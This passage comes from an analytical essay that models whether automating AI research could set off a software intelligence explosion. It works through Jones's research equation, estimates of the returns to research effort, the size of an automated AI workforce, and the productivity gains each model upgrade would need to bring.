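Laplace's rule soon predicts that coin about as well, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, because they can notice that heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule can't account for. In the same way, humans are more general than octopuses, which is why humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't.

That seems to me to answer the theorem completely, but the point about culture only partially. Yudkowsky replies that children have always had people around them, so evolution had no reason to make them able to manage alone. He adds that DeepMind's self-taught Go program became superhuman in only three days, though most subjects are messier than Go. A stronger reply in 2026 is that a language model gets a large part of human culture from its training text, and can use laboratories and other people's knowledge as a scientist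 does. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, including with tools. An AI could gain a lot of intelligence and still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Chollet also argues that science already improves itself, because scientists use each generation of instruments and computers to build the next, yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the resources going into it grew exponentially. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to increase at the same linear pace. Yudkowsky's usual reply is that scientists could never use their discoveries to give themselves better brains. A simpler difference is that a discovery in AI can increase the amount of research that the same chips perform, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't produce more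 physicists.

### Ten per cent more of what?

A "steady pace" in science is hard to define, and so is what it means for one machine to be 10% more intelligent than another. Ord points out that people disagree about what intelligence is. Chollet, for instance, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system that needs half as much practice as another could be more intelligent without being able to do anything more. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have no agreed way to attach numbers to the ranking.

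After 2006, chess programs gained 47 Elo points a year. That is linear growth in rating but exponential growth in the odds of winning, which rose 31% a year. Percentage changes in the rating itself are meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 2000 to 2200 is 10%, but if the chess authorities added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, the same rise would be under 7%, with no change to any game.

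*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) raises the same objection about intelligence, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers had already acknowledged that if his argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, and he restricted the argument to measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence. But we can't tell by intuition whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially.

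The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's remaining argument. He cites a survey in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. For chess and Go, that result depends on measuring skill in Elo. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows exponential improvement, and the odds of winning would qualify. He could fairly answer that being good at chess is very different from being good at AI research, but the same objection applies to his own evidence.

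His disagreement with Bostrom about chips has the same source, and it could persist even if they agreed on every fact about the history of computing. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew 18-fold, while a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. If progress is counted in transistors, the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 150,000, so recalcitrance dropped almost as Bostrom assumed. If progress is counted in doublings, the effort per unit rose 18-fold, and Thorstad is right that recalcitrance increased.

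Some conclusions don't depend on the scale used to measure AI capability. For example, Ord shows that if a measure reaches infinity at a definite date, its logarithm does too. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale. Even a real infinity might be harmless. If a machine stops making mistakes, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but this only means that its reliability has reached 100%. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would mean perfect performance on tasks of that kind, and the system might still be bad at other things.

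Modellers can avoid having to measure intelligence by measuring something else that affects the loop directly. Many recent models use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when an AI system needs half as much computing power to reach a given capability. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Ord says this describes a "labour explosion" and not really an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may be a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves cleverer.

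### Research ability against difficulty

Suppose that each advance in AI takes twice as much research effort as the one before. In most sciences, society has to supply the extra effort, and if it doubles the effort each time, advances arrive at a steady pace, which is how Chollet pictures science. Now suppose that research gets harder at the same rate, but the advances themselves increase the research effort available. Progress speeds up if each advance triples that effort, because the next one takes two-thirds as long as the last. It slows down if each advance increases the effort by only half, because the next one then takes a third longer.

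More copies of an AI system may not add research effort in proportion, either. In the discussion under *rebooting the singularity*, Davidson's co-author imagines copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. He thinks the copies might contribute more than the same number of new employees, because a company that keeps hiring must accept weaker candidates. A critic answers that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". If the critic is right, tripling the number of Avas might less than double the research done, and in this example progress slows down unless research at least doubles.

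## When does the feedback loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion use an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. The models use it to compare the research that each advance adds with the extra difficulty of the next one.

### Jones's equation

Applied to AI, the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}$$

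Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given capability needs), and the left-hand side is how fast it rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. On that measure, *A* doubled about nine and a half times in seven years.

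*E* is research effort, which for now can mean the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more of them work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only 2<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 1.6, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

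The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of fish that AI researchers have already caught: removing duplicated text from training data, and getting the right balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Nobody can make either discovery again. Dividing the equation by *A* shows how β works:

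$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, as in Kremer's population model.

With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, the growth rate must fall. To keep it steady, *E*<sup>λ</sup> has to grow as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>, which means that *A* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

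$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, so *r* is also the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative effort doubles. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, a field has to double its workforce about every eight months to double its efficiency every year. Jones thought something similar had happened in the world economy, where ideas got harder to find but technology kept growing exponentially because the population did.

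### Closing the loop

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to efficiency, or *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}(kA)^{\lambda} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}$$

The growth rate is therefore *cA*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which exponent is larger.

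| Returns to research effort | Growth rate as *A* rises | Each doubling takes | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1 (λ < β) | Falls | Longer than the last | Slower than exponential |
| *r* = 1 (λ = β) | Stays the same | As long as the last | Exponential |
| *r* above 1 (λ > β) | Rises | Less time than the last | Hyperbolic |

Cunningham and colleagues call the outcome in the top row "fizzling out", but progress never stops, because the equation sets no upper limit on *A*. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, for example, *A* grows roughly with the square of time, so each year's gain is larger than the last in absolute terms but smaller as a percentage.

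Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, called *p* here. Both *p* and the ratio *r* = λ/β are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one shows whether the loop speeds up. They are equal when β is 1, which makes them easy to confuse, but when λ is 1 and β is 0.5, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.5.

The idea of closing the loop predates Jones's equation. Ord describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. In Jones's terms, the model has λ = 1 and β = 0, where β = 0 means that new ideas don't get harder to find.

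### Seventeen months or nine years

With less generous assumptions, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling takes about 76% (2<sup>−0.39</sup>) as long as the one before.

Those exponents give an *r* of about 1.39. The table compares this case with two others. In the first, *r* is exactly 1. In the second, λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so *r* is 0.7 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

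| Doubling of *A* | Months it takes if *r* = 1.39 | If *r* = 1 | If *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| **All nine together** | **17** | **40.5** | **107** |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient. In Chan and colleagues' case, this takes about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start. When *r* is 0.7, the same improvement takes almost nine years, and the last doubling takes two years.

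Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation isn't enough to justify Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because machines do all of the research in the slow case too.

If the first doubling takes longer, everything else takes proportionally longer. Doublings in the GPT-2 measurement took about nine months on average. At that pace, the 17 months would become 34.

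In the fast case, the model also gives a date for infinity. The doubling times form a geometric series, and adding up all of them gives

$$\frac{4.5}{1 - 2^{-0.39}} \approx 19 \text{ months}$$

That is only two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. In any version of the equation with constant exponents and *r* above 1, a tenfold speedup comes after exactly 90% of the time to infinity. Like Kremer's curve, the equation must stop fitting reality before it reaches infinity, and it could easily do so before the tenfold speedup.

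Even very explosive growth needn't head for infinity at a definite date. Ord considers a world in which each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another's work. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A\log A$$

Each doubling of *A* now adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, so the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... *A* therefore outgrows every exponential, but it stays finite on any given date because the doubling times have no finite sum. Ord acknowledges that this result would fail with slightly more stepping on toes or fishing out.

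### A suspicious exponent

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated effort should keep the gain to double at most. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to 1 or below for this reason. The 1.40 figure goes back to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who acknowledge in a footnote that such an exponent is unrealistic. They say they have too little data to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio between them is more reliable.

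That hope is reasonable. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, we can infer from their growth only how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits such a record just as well as a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505. Both pairs also imply the same thing about whether the loop speeds up, but they imply different things about how quickly.

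| λ | β | *r* | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 32 |

If the estimate of *r* is right but λ has a more believable value, Chan and colleagues' 17 months becomes about two or three years. The explosion would still happen, but it would be a mistake to plan around the shorter figure.

### How many AI researchers?

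The constant *k* determines how much research the chips can do when the loop closes. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that first automated workforce by dividing the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a developer can generate in a day by the number that correspond to one researcher's working day:

$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}}{5 \times 10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{researchers}$$

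The top figure is for OpenAI. The bottom one is the average amount that AI models wrote during runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* shows that the estimate depends heavily on how many tokens it takes to match a given amount of human work. It starts from about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods to get a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

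A third method compares chips with brains. OpenAI had enough inference compute for around 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, as in Carlsmith's middle estimate, that compute matches only about 100,000 people. Even this is roughly ten times the total staff of the leading AI companies, by Epoch AI's count, and not all of those staff are researchers.

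These numbers apply to a future system that is as good as an expert and costs about as much to run as current systems. OpenAI could not have replaced millions of researchers with GPT-5, which was unable to do much of their work regardless of cost. If expert-level research takes a hundred times as many tokens, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 200,000. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI uses all of its inference compute for research, leaving none for its customers.

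The workforce would then grow as efficiency improved. If it doubled every 4.5 months, it would grow a hundredfold in two and a half years. Chan and colleagues say the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. After nine doublings, 20 million AI researchers would become 10 billion, more than the number of people alive.

### When there are too many researchers

Both worked examples begin at today's pace, which assumes that the automated workforce at first does no more than the human one it replaced. But if a company went from thousands of researchers to millions, its research effort would increase about a thousandfold, and by Jones's equation progress would speed up by a factor of 1,000<sup>λ</sup>. With λ at 0.7, progress would be 126 times faster, and the first doubling would take 26 hours. With λ at 1.4, it would be nearly 16,000 times faster, and the first doubling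 would take 12 minutes. Neither time is believable, because a single large training run takes months.

Jones's equation was meant for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how many of them can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) tries to fix this. His example is a robot factory where engineers are looking for cheaper ways to make the robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

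In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or what he calls parallelization technology. By this he means the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. A good simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would software that lets a large team of AI agents share a project.

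If these tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual conclusions about *r* still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, although an *r* below 1 still rules one out on fixed inputs.

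Hardly anyone has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers usually held back research more in the past, so historical growth is weak evidence about the limits of parallelization. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs, so he expects the switch from people to machines to bring a large jump in how many can work together. He also proposes an experiment that would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which adding more agents stops helping.

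### More researchers or better ones?

The equation accounts for the number of researchers but not their ability. Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Ho and Whitfill raise the same objection about machines, arguing that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little.

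Chan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving *A* two possible meanings. If *A* measures how efficiently a system runs, *E* = *kA* follows from arithmetic, because halving the compute each system needs doubles the number of AI researchers that the same compute can run. If *A* measures training efficiency, a gain lets developers train a more capable system with the same compute, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling *A* is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", and the existing estimates of *r* for AI research are for training efficiency.

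The result depends heavily on the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to training efficiency, *A*. If effort instead grows as *A*<sup>*m*</sup>, the loop speeds up only if *m*λ is greater than β. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, *m* has to be above 0.72, so a doubling of training efficiency must add at least 65% to the research that the AI workforce can do. If it adds only 50%, progress fades.

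The equation could underestimate or overestimate the returns. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, gains in capability may be worth far more than the equation implies. But Ho and Whitfill suspect that intelligence itself has risen more slowly than efficiency, which would lower the returns.

Tadepalli's own model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work each chip does on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so extra effort on some can't fully make up for neglect of the rest. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires capability and efficiency each to improve fast enough.

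This explosion doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's equations, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the explosion depends on how fast that share shrinks. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well tasks can substitute for one another, halving the human-only share raises the maximum amount of research possible with unlimited AI labour about sixfold.

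### If the exponents change

Jones's equation also leaves out experimental compute and data, so applying it to a fully automated loop assumes that neither runs short. If either did, extra AI researchers would achieve less, and λ would effectively fall. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't assume constant exponents, and they warn that a loop that speeds up today may not do so forever. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually drop below 1, because computation has physical limits.

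A temporary acceleration could still be enormous. Suppose that λ and β have Chan and colleagues' values for the first five doublings, and then change to 0.7 and 1. By then, progress is nearly four times as fast as at the start. It slows after the change, but *A* doubles another six and a half times before progress returns to its original pace. At that point, less than three years after the start, the software is about 2,900 times as efficient.

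## How large are the returns to AI research?

Estimates of *r* come from history, because nobody has yet run a fully automated AI company to see whether its progress speeds up. Over a given period, researchers divide the number of times a technology's performance doubled by the number of times the research effort behind it doubled.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues collected the standard evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The 18-fold growth in chip research between 1971 and 2014 amounts to 4.2 doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21.5 times in the same period. For chips, therefore,

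$$r \approx \frac{21.5}{4.2} \approx 5$$

Returns look very different in farming, where American corn yields almost doubled between 1969 and 2009 but research on better corn seed grew 23-fold, so *r* was about 0.2. In medicine, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year less than doubled. For the American economy as a whole, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, divide productivity growth of 1.41% a year by growth in research effort of 5.15% a year and get an *r* of 0.27.

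Chip progress did not become explosive despite an *r* of 5, because transistors don't do research and people had to supply the extra effort. The threshold of 1 matters only where the improved product does the research itself. Since *r* differs by a factor of 25 between corn and chips, we can't infer its value for AI from other industries.

The estimate for corn also depends heavily on which research is counted. If research on protecting crops from pests and weeds is included, effort grew only about fivefold, and *r* doubles to 0.4. Bloom and colleagues gave up on an estimate for the falling price of light because they couldn't say how much of the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to include. For the whole economy, Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that research effort had no effect on productivity. It presumably had some, so the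 problem is more likely to be in how effort was measured.

### The estimates for AI

Erdil and colleagues also applied the method to software. They took the pace of progress in four fields from earlier studies, and measured effort by counting the different authors who had published on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled every 9 months and the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, so simple division gives an *r* of 1.45. Their more careful statistical estimates are as follows.

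| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

These intervals are based on a single average growth rate per field. Erdil and colleagues started from a very vague assumption, that *r* was between 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability, and updated it on that one number. They warn that with so little data nobody can check whether Jones's equation fits the field.

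Computer chess has much better data. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a long public record of its strength, and its developers test proposed changes on a shared network that logs the number of tests run each day. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of strength and took the number of tests as the measure of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, but this assumes that progress has settled into a steady pace. When they fitted the full equation to the whole record, *r* was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate, from the best-measured case in software, is below 1, but the true value could be slightly above 1.

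Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from these figures and give most weight to computer vision, the closest of the five to modern AI. They add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7%, which suggests an *r* of 4. They say this estimate needs "an especially large grain of salt". After allowing for kinds of progress that the efficiency figures miss, their best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4.

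In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, this time counting papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. Language models had the highest estimate and were the only one of the three fields whose 90% interval was entirely above 1.

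All three teams found that *r* is probably above 1, but their findings aren't independent. Eth and Davidson borrowed most of their estimates from Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill used the same statistical method with similar data. If counting authors or papers is a bad way to measure effort, all three are wrong in the same direction.

### Who did the work?

Counting authors could easily make *r* too high, because it can understate how fast research effort grew. Many of the people who improve language models work for companies that now publish little of their best research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025. Counting authors also leaves out computing power. If researchers in 2024 had many times the experimental compute of researchers in 2020, some of the progress attributed to people came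 from their chips.

Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for both problems by measuring effort at one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew at a rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. (These are continuous rates, on which a yearly tripling is 1.1.) Compute made up about two-thirds of what OpenAI spent on research, so it gets two-thirds of the weight. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, so

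$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This estimate of *r* is just below 1. It barely changes whether the compute share is 59% or 75%, the two ends of the range, but it is more sensitive to the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which software improved 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which alone would raise *r* to about 1.09.

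There is also a bias in the other direction, because OpenAI's researchers also used ideas from universities, where staff and compute grew more slowly. A better measure that included universities would show slower growth in effort, and so a higher *r*. Ho and Whitfill think this probably makes the true value higher than their estimate, though they admit that academic ideas may be less useful at the scale companies work at.

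These estimates apply when compute keeps growing. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay roughly fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, each estimate should then fall by about two-thirds. Even their highest would fall from 1.9 to 0.63.

### Improvements that need bigger computers

The figure for progress may also have a problem involving compute. Most of these calculations take their "tripling every year" from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). According to that paper, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

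They began with ablation experiments, replacing one improvement at a time in a small modern language model with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times, so some improvements evidently fix the same problem. Adding published estimates for three things they hadn't tested, including better training data, brought the total to about 76 times, which left a factor of nearly 300 to explain.

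Their explanation is that some inventions save more compute the more of it a developer uses. The main one is the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. As compute grows, a model's error falls towards a floor that no training can get below, and the part of the error above the floor shrinks roughly as $C^{-\alpha}$, where *C* is compute. If α is larger for the new design than for the old one, the factor by which the new one saves compute is proportional to

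$$C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

which keeps growing with *C*. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy level of performance and 29 times at a harder one. By contrast, when they compared a current transformer with one that lacked the main improvements made since 2017, the slopes were almost the same.

The other invention that depends on scale is a rule for dividing training compute between model size and the amount of text. Developers used to follow Kaplan scaling, a 2020 analysis that favoured larger models over more text. Chinchilla scaling replaced it in 2022 and increases both in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at small amounts of compute, but Kaplan scaling wastes more and more compute as the amount grows.

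Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the budgets of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Times as efficient at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

This is nearly 12 doublings, and more than 10 of them came from the two inventions that depend on scale. A developer with a very small budget would have gained only about 20-fold in the same years, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

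The measured rate of progress can even depend on which older design is used for comparison. In a hypothetical series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year without any new invention, because each model is bigger than the last. The advantage over a plain transformer stays at a factor of two.

This could greatly lower estimates of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the slower rate is 44% of the faster one. If progress also slowed to 44% of its previous rate once compute stopped growing, Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate of *r* would fall from 1.9 to 0.84.

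That condition is far from certain, though. A company whose compute stopped growing tomorrow would keep its enormous stock of chips and every algorithm that works well on them. It would lose the further gains that come from scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. With a fixed stock, they would look for different things, as university laboratories already do. This is reasonable, but there is little evidence yet that the search would be as successful.

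The largest model in these experiments was tiny, with 29 million adjustable weights, so the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues note that small changes in the slopes would alter it considerably, and that LSTMs might have done better with as much tuning as transformers have had. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in slope across published models and found them negligible. A controlled experiment seems better evidence on this point than a statistical fit to papers that differ in many ways, but the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained.

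### What the efficiency figures leave out

The 22,000 and 3,360 figures both exclude post-training. A language model that reasons at length before answering is far more capable than its predecessor with the same pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved capability about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have, although such models cost more to run.

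Eth and Davidson think accounting for omissions of this kind could double *r*. They point to an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after pretraining were worth a threefold increase in compute each year, about as much as improvements in pretraining itself. If output grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale and effort didn't change, *r* would double. They suggest doubling *r* again to account for new abilities that can't be measured as savings in compute.

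But effort probably did change. Post-training of this sort hardly existed before 2020 and then grew into a large part of what AI companies do, so research effort on it must have grown much faster than in older fields. An estimate that includes the results of post-training should also include the researchers and computers used for it. The correction should therefore raise *r*, but probably by less than a factor of two.

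Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as something "only a handful of people in the world truly understand". Cunningham and colleagues take from it an estimate that software as a whole improves tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.1 times as fast as the usual estimate of threefold a year. The choice between these estimates can therefore double *r*, even if the estimate of research effort stays the same.

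### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI would have to raise researchers' productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration, then compare that with the gains researchers report.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a shop sells 2% less after raising its prices by 1%, the elasticity of sales to price is −2. For the AI loop, the condition is

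$$r \times \varepsilon_{C,A} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability. More research effort makes AI more efficient, greater efficiency makes it more capable, and greater capability adds research effort. The product of the three elasticities is the factor by which one pass through this loop multiplies an improvement. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

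They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is simply the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point. For *r* they use 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. For $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ they use 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition becomes

$$1 \times 6.5 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

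Each ECI point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so this upgrade alone would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

Opus 4.8 also scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

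$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% per point, well short of 15%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

At 9% per point, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency make research about 48% more productive. But with an *r* of 1, the next doubling needs twice as much effort, so progress slows unless more people or chips make up the difference.

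### How far to trust the nine and the fifteen

The threshold depends on *r*, which nobody can estimate precisely. If *r* is 1.9, the threshold falls to 8% per point and the reported gains are already enough. If it is 0.5, the threshold rises to 31%. With everything else unchanged, the gains become enough at an *r* of about 1.8, which is inside Ho and Whitfill's range. So the calculation can rule out that self-sustaining acceleration has begun only if there is already reason to believe that *r* is well below 1.8.

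The estimate of 6.5 is firmer, because capability has risen fairly steadily with training compute over a wide range. But Cunningham and colleagues got it by measuring the effect of extra compute and assuming that better algorithms have the same effect. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the two effects can differ.

The 9% figure is the weakest. It relies on a fourfold gain that staff reported for themselves, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only 4% per point. A gain in people's own output also overstates the gain in research, since people are only one input to research. The fourfold gain and the 16 points also don't quite match, because the staff survey appeared with Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for a different model.

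However, an average over 16 points probably understates what the latest point is worth, since early coding assistants did little for research. If productivity doubled over the first ten points and doubled again over the last six, the recent rate would be nearly 12%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

Their paper also allows a check that doesn't rely on surveys. In a simple model, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by a number that measures how far a more capable system can substitute for more copies of a weaker one. Estimates put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the number is 0.3, and slightly more than the whole budget if it is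 0.15. The estimates are from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the threshold is hard to reach when *r* is 1.

### Measurements that would help

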